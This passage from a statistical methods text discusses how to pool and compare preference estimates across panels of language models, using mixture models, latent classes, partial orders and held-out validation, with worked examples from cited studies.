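A constant bias towards the first option could not have caused the violations of transitivity, because the probability of choosing an item, averaged over both orders, would still rise with its lead in score. Prompt wording, however, may have affected the mixture. Chawla and colleagues checked for violations within each wording but fitted the mixture to counts pooled over all four. Half the joke prompts told the language model that it was a professional comedian. If that changed its ranking of jokes, the fitted mixture would contain two orderings even though the model had only one per prompt. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording would test this.

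Similarity between options can also break transitivity. Suppose a language model must choose between two doctors who differ only in that the first is crossing legally and the second illegally. Even a mild preference for the law-abiding may lead it to choose the first doctor 99% of the time. If it also chooses the second doctor over a child 55% of the time, transitivity requires it to choose the first doctor over the child at least 99% of the time. But the first doctor and the child differ in age, profession and much else, so the true rate might be 60%. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this kind of correlated noise from multiple orderings.

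The design limits what any analysis could recover, because the fit uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that such data determine the parameters of a mixture of two orderings except in rare special cases. This requires at least five items. With four, a mixture of two Bradley–Terry orderings has seven free parameters and only six win rates to determine them, while with five it has nine parameters and ten win rates. The theorem assumes that the data come from such a mixture, so it isn't evidence that they do.

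Asking several questions in one conversation would give more direct evidence. If a language model consistently protects the vulnerable in some conversations and the high-status in others, its answers to different dilemmas will be correlated. It will tend to save the pregnant woman in the second dilemma in the same conversations where it saves the child in the first. Separate win rates for the two dilemmas can't show this correlation. The experimenter would have to vary the order of the questions, because a language model may also match its later answers to its first for consistency.

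### Switching within models and spread between them

A mixed logit with one coefficient per language model can estimate differences between identical models when each conversation contains several questions. Suppose that in each conversation, every model in a panel has a coefficient on redistribution of either +2 or −2, with equal probability. A researcher holds ten conversations with each model and asks 20 one-step questions in each. By chance, some models will have the +2 coefficient in six or seven conversations and others in only three or four. The mixed logit would then estimate a standard deviation of about 0.47 between the models' coefficients, even though the models are identical.

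Asking each question in a new conversation removes the false spread, but every estimate then approaches zero and the results no longer show the switching. If the models use the two coefficients in different proportions, their averages also differ. A model that uses +2 in 70% of conversations gets a coefficient of about 0.63 from one-step questions, and one that uses it in 30% gets about −0.63. The first appears to mildly support redistribution and the second to mildly oppose it, although both switch between the same strong positions.

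A latent-class model can represent this if class membership belongs to the conversation instead of the language model. For conversation s with language model j, the probability of all the answers is

L_js = Σ_c π_jc S_js(β_c)

All language models in the panel share the coefficients β_c of each class, but each language model j has its own class weights π_jc. The analyst can then pool the weights by estimating how they vary across language models. An ordinary latent-class model is the special case in which each language model has a weight of 1 on one class and 0 on the others. The extended version needs several varied questions per conversation and is useful only if different language models share classes.

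### Grouping language models by joint consistency

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) looked for shared moral preferences without assuming a logit model. In October 2024, the study had 39 language models rate their agreement, from 0 to 5, with five moral statements, such as that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. The models then completed 160 rounds in which they had to choose among 100 complete sets of answers.

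All the options in a round satisfied the same budget. In one round, for instance, the answers q₁ to q₅ had to meet

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

so a point of agreement with the first statement cost twice as much as a point on any other. Other rounds changed which statement cost double, or charged for disagreement instead of agreement.

Choosing X when Y costs no more reveals a preference for X over Y. A contradiction arises if other choices, directly or through a chain, reveal a preference for Y over X. Formally, the test is whether the choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which holds if and only if some utility function can explain all of them. To measure how serious the contradictions are, Seror counts a preference only if the rejected option costs no more than a fraction e of the chosen option's cost. The consistency index is the highest e that leaves no contradictions,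 so a perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

The highest score was 0.417. Seror warns against interpreting such low values directly, because the 100 options may not have included the one a consistent chooser would want. The test instead compares each language model's score with the scores of 1,000 datasets of random choices from the same menus. Seven language models scored in the top 5%, and two of them in the top 1%.

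If all 39 language models chose at random, about two would be in the top 5%, so seven is good evidence that some of them were not choosing at random. It doesn't show which ones, since none of the seven would pass after a standard correction for 39 tests. For five of the models that failed, more than 95% of the random datasets scored at least as high, and chance would again produce only about two such models. Random choice therefore seems a poor description of some failing models too, and habits other than moral preference may explain some of the passes.

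Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal answers, which all lay between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale. Mostly random choices would give similar estimates, because the menus favour high and low answers about equally, so these estimates need not indicate moderate views. Llama 3.2 (1B) answered 0 to all five statements when it could choose freely, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

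### A similarity network and a latent-class model

Seror then compared the seven passing language models in four steps:

1. Draw 20 rounds at random from each language model and combine them into one dataset.
2. Find the largest set of language models whose combined choices have no contradictions at e = 0.333, and call it a type.
3. Remove that set and repeat until every language model has a type.
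4. Do this for 500 datasets, and record how often each pair shares a type.

The resulting similarities ranged from 24% to 48% and averaged about 35% over the 21 pairs. If we link every pair with a similarity of at least 30%, six of the seven language models are all linked to each other. If we raise the threshold to 45%, only Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5 110B remain linked. Seror concludes that the models share a core of moral reasoning but differ in degree.

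A similarity of 35% does not establish a shared core, because the study does not report similarities for copies of one language model or for random choosers. Two copies might also share a type only half the time, and seven random choosers might do so a third of the time. The percentages also depend on how many rounds each dataset contains. With more rounds, contradictions between two models become more likely, and Seror notes that using nearly all 160 would give the same partition every time.

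Members of a latent class have the same probability of each answer, but members of one of Seror's types may have made very different choices, as long as they are compatible with a common utility function. Seror's method avoids assuming a particular formula, but gives no class coefficients or predicted choice rates. Its similarities still take intermediate values because each dataset includes only a few of the choices, whereas class membership probabilities in a long panel are nearly always close to 0 or 1.

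### Choosing the number of classes

Analysts usually fit a latent-class model with one class, then two, then three, and compare them. More classes generally fit better, so the Bayesian information criterion favors a larger model only if the log-likelihood rises by more than half the logarithm of the number of observations for each extra parameter. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test is not valid here, because the second class's coefficients have no meaning if there is only one class. Analysts can instead simulate datasets from the smaller model, fit both models to each, and see how much the larger model improves the fit by chance.

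With language models, these methods will often find classes where none exist. Suppose the price coefficients of 12 language models follow a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each model answers 2,000 questions, which gives a standard error of 0.05. Splitting the models into two classes, above and below the mean, would raise the log-likelihood by roughly 340 points. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires a gain of only about 10 points to justify the two extra parameters, even if we count all 24,000 answers as observations. Adding classes would keep improving the BIC until the models were split into about five narrow bands.

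The criterion correctly rejects a single coefficient for all 12 language models, but it does not test whether they form groups. The analyst can check this by comparing the separate estimates within each class. If the members of a class share a coefficient, their estimates should vary by no more than the standard error. In the example with two classes, they would vary by about 0.30, six times the standard error. A mixed logit with a continuous distribution would describe this panel better.

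Another approach is to put a prior on the number of classes and estimate that number along with the model's other parameters. Chawla and colleagues used a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new classes to appear as data accumulate. Under this prior, the expected number of classes after m comparisons is about γ log(1 + m/γ), where the analyst sets γ. For 100,000 comparisons, this is 1.4 when γ is 0.1 and 6.1 when γ is 0.5. The data can override the prior, but repeating the same questions raises the prior's expected number of classes even if the language model's behaviour has not changed.

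The assumed form of the noise can matter as much as the prior. In *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) grouped 111 participants in Ghana by their rankings of sweet-potato varieties. One noise model gave three groups, of 63, 40 and 8 people, while two others put everyone in a single group. The three-group version had the best estimated predictive fit, but its groups still depend on the noise model. An analyst grouping language models should at least check whether the same language models stay together when the noise model or the prompt wording changes.

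### Shared rankings with some pairs left open

Li and colleagues also relax the assumption that members of a group must rank every pair of items. Their models use partial orders, which rank some pairs and leave others unranked. Each item has K hidden scores, and one item ranks above another only if it scores higher on all K. Suppose a group's two scores are 3 and 2 for honesty, 2 and 1 for politeness, and 1 and 3 for brevity. Honesty ranks above politeness, but brevity is unranked against both because it is lower on the first score and higher on the second.

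Without noise, a subject always chooses the higher item of a ranked pair and picks at random from an unranked pair. Unranked items are different from items with equal Bradley–Terry scores. If brevity had the same score as both honesty and politeness, then honesty and politeness would also have the same score. In a partial order, brevity can be unranked against both and win half its comparisons with each, even though honesty always beats politeness.

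A partial order can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity without any switching, so it is a natural alternative to the mixture of orderings. But a single partial order with random errors can't produce a cycle in which each option beats the next most of the time. GPT-OSS showed such a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

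The hierarchical version links each group's hidden scores to a shared set. If u₀ is an item's shared score, the score in group g is

u_g = r·u₀ + √(1 − r²)·e_g

where e_g is a departure specific to the group, with the same distribution as u₀. At r = 0 the groups are independent, and at r = 1 they have identical scores. The data determine r, which makes this partial pooling of rankings. Unlike shrinkage of a coefficient, it can leave a pair open in one group and ranked in another.

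A model can treat each subject as a separate group, or sort subjects into clusters that each share one partial order. Li and colleagues sorted 46 listeners, who each made 30 choices between pairs of sounds. All of a listener's answers went into the same cluster, so the clusters describe people, unlike the orderings that Chawla and colleagues found in human moral choices. About 80% of the listeners had cycles in their choices. Partial orders had a much better WAIC (an estimate of predictive error where lower is better) than a mixture of complete Plackett–Luce rankings, at 1,594 against 2,047. Plackett–Luce extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. Several clusters had a broad group of unranked favourites, which a complete ranking would have forced into an order, and a few sounds that were clearly worse.

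Li and colleagues also analysed 60 sequences of actions for setting up cloud services, 54 of them generated by language models. On nearly every measure, pooling data across six kinds of task recovered the required order of steps at least as well as fitting each kind separately. The groups were tasks, and the order reflected technical requirements, so this is evidence about the method rather than about language models' preferences.

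For a preference panel, each language model could take the place of a listener. A cluster of models might then rank honesty above flattery without ranking honesty and kindness against each other. The type of question would matter, because comparing two items reveals little about a whole partial order. In simulations with 5 to 20 questions per subject, the accuracy of the recovered rankings (an F1 score, with a maximum of 1) averaged 0.46 when each question compared two items and 0.81 when each asked for a ranking of ten. Language models can answer far more than 20 questions, which should narrow the gap.

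More data would also show a weakness in the simplest noise model, which allows only three win rates for a pair: one for the higher-ranked item, one for the lower-ranked item, and 50% for an unranked pair. It could not fit a language model that picks honesty over kindness 70% of the time and honesty over flattery 95% of the time. Li and colleagues' weighted version handles this better by making errors less likely when the items' average scores are further apart.

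## Testing a pooled model: panel size, related models and held-out data

A pooled model can fit thousands of choices closely and still misestimate how much language models differ. That estimate depends mainly on how many language models the panel contains and how closely related they are. Neither a high likelihood nor small standard errors on the individual coefficients will reveal an error in it. Predicting held-out choices can reveal some errors, but only if the analyst holds out the right choices.

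### How little a small panel shows about spread

Suppose an analyst knew the exact coefficients of J language models, and these were random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The natural estimate of τ is s, the standard deviation of the J numbers. The quantity (J − 1)s²/τ² follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of J − 1 and a variance of 2(J − 1). The relative standard error of s² is therefore √(2/(J − 1)), and that of s is about half as large:

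relative standard error of s ≈ 1/√(2(J − 1))

The table applies this to an estimated standard deviation of 0.5, with intervals from the chi-squared distribution.

| Language models | Relative standard error | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32% | 0.31 to 1.23 |
| 12 | 21% | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.38 to 0.73 |
| 51 | 10% | 0.42 to 0.62 |

Asking more questions would not narrow these intervals, because the calculation already assumes that the coefficients are known exactly. The intervals would be wider if the coefficients' distribution had heavier tails. With 20 language models, for example, a double-exponential distribution would raise the relative standard error from 16% to about 25%.

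*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* illustrates this with a panel of six models. It tested whether they could distinguish words they had generated from words the user had supplied, and counted how often they failed to copy a supplied word. When the researchers treated the six as a sample from a wider population, differences between models accounted for 36% of the variance in copying errors. They call such estimates "indicative rather than precise". The chi-squared calculation gives a range of about 20% to almost 80% for the true share. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but four were versions of Gemma 3 and the other two were Llama models.

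In the same fit, spreading the task over several turns of conversation reduced copying errors, with a z-value of −10.9. But language models can differ in this fit only in their average error rate, and the effect of the extra turns is assumed to be the same for all of them. Errors fell in five models and rose in Gemma 3 (27B), from 0% to 14.6%. The z-value is therefore good evidence about the average effect in these six models, but it greatly overstates how sure we can be about the effect in a seventh. A random slope, which lets the effect vary across models, would give a more cautious forecast.

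### Related models count for less

Suppose a panel has 20 language models, four from each of five families. Coefficients within a family correlate at 0.5, and different families are independent. Half the variance then lies between families, where the panel has five cases, and half lies between versions, where it has 20:

variance of the mean = 0.5τ²/5 + 0.5τ²/20 = τ²/8

The 20 models carry about as much information on the mean as eight independent models, which would give the same variance. In general, J models in families of m, with a correlation of ρ inside each family, are equivalent to J/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Adding a hundred more versions to each of the five families would still leave the panel equivalent to fewer than ten independent models. Adding one model from each of two new families would bring it to ten, if the analyst weights the family averages suitably. Having only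 five families also leaves the standard deviation between families uncertain by at least 35%.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual accuracy, accounts for related models by giving each model family its own intercept and its own effect of model size, each with a normal distribution across families. According to the study, a regression without these terms would treat results from related models as independent and report confidence intervals that are too narrow. In a preference model, the same structure would let larger models be more sensitive to price in one family and less so in another.

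It is unclear how strongly preferences correlate within model families. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they affected each language model's responses. The rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini, correlated at 0.44, while correlations between families were close to zero. The within-family figure comes from only one pair, and the study measured the effects of adjectives, not preferences. In Kireyev's hotel-brand estimates, models from the same provider were no more similar than models from different providers. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore only an illustration, and the true value probably differs from one coefficient to another.

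Language models can also resemble each other across families. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared the answers of 23 language models to the same prompts. In almost all languages and families, the models' answers were more alike than people's were. The exceptions involved two very small models whose output outside English often made no sense. A tendency that every language model shares is part of the mean, so it does not make the mean less precise, but it also does not appear in the spread within the panel. A forecast for a model trained in a very different way would therefore understate the uncertainty.

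### What a population of language models could mean

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, build family differences into a model of test scores. Each language model has several latent skills, such as mathematics and instruction following, and its skills are

θ = α + Bx

where α is a random term shared by the whole family, x contains the model's size and the amount of its training data, and B holds their effects, which are the same in every family. A further equation turns the skills into scores on 12 benchmarks. For preferences, θ could be a language model's coefficients.

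The equation has no term for an individual language model, so it assigns identical skills to two versions with the same size and training data. A preference model should add such a term, because fine-tuning can change preferences without changing the size. Cai and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base model. Their 285 language models form 170 families, an average of fewer than two models per family. Having many families helps in estimating how much families differ, but this grouping treats Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as independent, although one derives from the other. Their proof that the estimates converge on the true values requires the number of families to grow, and adding models to existing families is not enough.

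Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping and do not claim that they are a probability sample. They describe α as a way to represent the differences between families. The standard errors then measure how much the estimates would vary if an imagined source, which statisticians call a superpopulation, kept producing families with the same distribution of α.

That interpretation is reasonable for describing current differences, but forecasts based on it depend on developers continuing to work in similar ways. If they all adopted a new training method, the old distribution might not cover the next generation. Researchers also influence the panel by choosing language models they can afford and access, and they often exclude those that do not behave like buyers.

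Some questions can be answered without assuming a superpopulation. If a company tests all five of the language models it is choosing among, the only uncertainty in their average and spread comes from measurement error. A regulator who wants to describe the models now on sale could list them and sample from the list, and should probably weight the average by how many people use each model.

### Why a better fit can give worse forecasts

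In their travel data, Hess and van Cranenburgh found that a mixed logit fitted far better than a plain logit but predicted new people's choices worse. Their explanation starts from a way of rewriting the likelihood. The probability of one person's whole record equals a chain of forecasts, each using all the earlier choices:

P(all choices) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

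In the earlier panel, half the subjects pick the safer option 90% of the time and half pick it 10% of the time. For a new subject's first choice, the mixture and a plain logit both forecast a 50% chance of the safer option. If the subject picks it, the mixture's forecast for the second choice rises to 82%, while the plain logit's stays at 50%. The mixture therefore improves on the plain logit only when forecasting for subjects with at least one recorded choice.

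Hess and van Cranenburgh divided the mixed logit's gain of 986 log-likelihood points into three parts.

| Source of the gain or loss | Points |
|---|---|
| Resemblance between one person's choices | +1,114 |
| Most that mixing could add on single choices | +115 |
| Accuracy on single choices lost by fitting whole records | −243 |

To separate the last two, they refitted the same mixed logit with per-choice averaging, which ignores who made each choice. On single choices, this version scored 115 points above the plain logit, while the usual estimates from whole records scored 128 points below it.

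The standard deviation of people's underlying taste for the bus was 2.68 in the fit to whole records and 0.02 in the fit to single choices. The spread was wider with whole records because people kept using the same mode, for instance to go home the way they came. Sensitivity to cost, however, varied less in the fit to whole records, so an analyst cannot correct that fit's distortions by reducing every spread in the same proportion.

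To test the effect of panel length, Hess and van Cranenburgh refitted the models using only each person's last 2, 5, 10 or 15 trips. The mixed logit's loss on single choices grew from 0.009 points per choice with two trips to 0.032 with the full records (a median of 23 trips per person). With two trips per person, the mixed logit gave the modes that new people chose a slightly higher average probability than the plain logit did, but with five or more trips it gave them a lower one.

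Some loss might occur even if the mixed logit were correct, so they measured how much. They simulated 20 datasets from one fitted mixed logit, using the real trips on offer, and refitted the models to each. The loss averaged 34 points and never exceeded about 46, compared with 242 in the corresponding real data. The mixed logit beat the plain logit on single choices in 18 of the 20 simulations. The real loss must therefore come mostly from a mismatch between the assumed model and the travellers. Accounting for habit, an obvious possible cause, by letting the previous trip affect the next one raised the loss from 242 points to 440.

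The size of the disadvantage depends on the measure. The mixed logit gave new people's chosen modes an average probability about four percentage points lower, but this measure rewards overconfident forecasts. The average log probability does not, and the gap on that measure was small (−0.450 against −0.440). Hess and van Cranenburgh also studied 2,147 people choosing between vaccines, using five choices from each person to fit the models. In these data, the mixture had a slightly better log probability than the model without mixing. It was much better in one scenario with unusually long waits and high fees, where it correctly predicted that 72% of people would choose a free vaccine, while the model without mixing predicted 83%.

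### Whether the problem carries over to language models

Some causes of this problem don't arise with language models. A model that answers each question in a fresh session cannot form habits, and a separate position term can account for a preference for the first option. But the assumed mixing distribution can still have the wrong shape. Hess and van Cranenburgh note that more people may have strong, persistent preferences than the distribution allows. A language model that never varies its answer is an extreme example of such a preference.

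The effect of panel length is visible in the panel of nine language models with a coefficient of 1 on free breakfast and a tenth that always chooses it. The table gives rough estimates from a mixed logit with a normal mixing distribution, for questions whose options differ only in whether they include free breakfast.

| Questions per language model | Estimated standard deviation | Implied share that dislike breakfast | Forecast that a new model picks breakfast |
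|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 10% | 75% |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 20% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 2.8 | 25% | 72% |

The language models behave identically in all three rows, but the tenth model's estimated coefficient grows with the number of questions and widens the distribution. A plain logit would forecast 76%, the panel's actual average. The mixed logit's forecast is only modestly off, since a different selection of ten models could easily move that average by 3 points. The more serious mistake is that the mixed logit wrongly implies that a quarter of language models dislike breakfast.

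The turning point of five to fifteen choices is specific to the travel data. If every language model had a moderate coefficient, longer panels would bring the estimated spread closer to the spread of the separate estimates, and the loss per choice would level off. With the right shape of distribution, the loss could be close to zero. Hess and van Cranenburgh studied only people, so finding out how large the loss is in practice requires running the check on a language-model panel.

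With long panels, the analyst can also forecast without a mixing distribution, by predicting the response to the new question from each language model's separate fit and averaging the predictions. In the breakfast example, this gives 76% at every panel length. It also gives the right rate on three-step questions for the panel of eight supporters and two opponents of redistribution, where complete pooling fails. The average depends on which language models are in the panel, and it works badly if the separate fits are noisy.

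### A testing procedure

No single test covers all these problems. The table lists six, in a sensible order.

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Simulate choices from known parameters and refit | Too few language models, uninformative questions, a prior that dominates the data, or faulty estimation |
| Hold out questions | A wrong utility formula, or overfitting |
| Hold out whole language models | A mixing distribution with the wrong centre, width or shape |
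| Hold out whole families | Forecasts that rely on close relatives in the panel |
| Compare complete, partial and no pooling | Too much shrinkage, or too little |
| Check predictions for each language model | Outliers, opposed groups and position bias that averages hide |

The simulation should use the real questions and the real number of language models, and it should be repeated many times. With six language models and a true standard deviation of 0.5, the coefficients in one simulated panel out of ten will have a standard deviation below 0.24 or above 0.74, even if the software works perfectly. Successful recovery does not show that the assumptions are true. The analyst should therefore also simulate panels that break them, with two opposed groups, identical copies or a language model that always takes the first option, and check the fitted results for each. Simulations from the fitted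 model can also serve as a benchmark, as in the travel study. If the loss on single choices is far larger in the real data than in any simulated panel, some assumption is wrong.

When holding out questions, the analyst should remove every repeat of a question and both orders of its options. If a question appears 20 times and the analyst removes four answers at random, the other 16 stay in the fit, and the test shows little about new questions. Holding out a whole prompt wording tests whether the estimates depend on that wording. *DEPART* held out whole languages. Its final model gives each language model its own sensitivity to how many tokens a language needs per word, and it omits a further term partly because that term did not improve predictions for the held-out languages.

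Holding out a language model means refitting without any of its answers and forecasting them from the mixing distribution. The analyst can check how often the held-out model's own coefficients fall inside the 90% forecast range. With 12 language models this is a weak test, because nine or fewer would fall inside about 11% of the time even if the ranges were correct. A second useful test is to add a few of the held-out model's answers and forecast the rest. In the travel data, observing a single trip raised the average probability assigned to a new person's later choices by about 0.06, more than the difference between the best and worst statistical models without that information.

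Leaving out one language model at a time can make forecasts look too accurate if other models from its family remain in the fit. In the panel of five families, three such models remain. If the overall mean is known, the typical forecast error is 0.79τ with those three models in the fit and τ for a model from a new family. Cai and colleagues held out larger language models but kept smaller ones from the same families, and nearly all their 95% intervals contained the real scores. This supports forecasts for a new size in a known family but does not test forecasts for a new family. Chawla and colleagues' test of multiple orderings held out pairs of items, so it does not test forecasts for new language models either.

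The analyst should compare the degrees of pooling by scoring them all on the same held-out answers with the logarithmic measure. If separate fits score better than partial pooling on new questions for language models already in the panel, this suggests that shrinkage has pulled some models too far. If partial pooling scores better, the separate fits contain noise that it removes. For held-out language models, the analyst should compare the mixing distribution with complete pooling and with the average of the separate predictions. If the mixing distribution scores clearly worse than either, its shape or spread is probably wrong. The uncertainty in these comparisons depends on the number of language models, not the number of choices. If one method scores better on nine of 12 models, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.15, however many questions each model answered.

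A pooled model can score well on average but predict badly for particular language models. In the redistribution panel, complete pooling predicts the average rate on one-step questions exactly, but it is 13 points too low for the eight supporters and 51 points too high for the two opponents. The analyst should compare predicted and actual rates for each language model, split by option order and wording. If one language model's errors are much larger than those in data simulated from the fitted model, the analyst can ask it more questions, add the missing term to the pooled model, or report its separate estimate alongside the pooled one.
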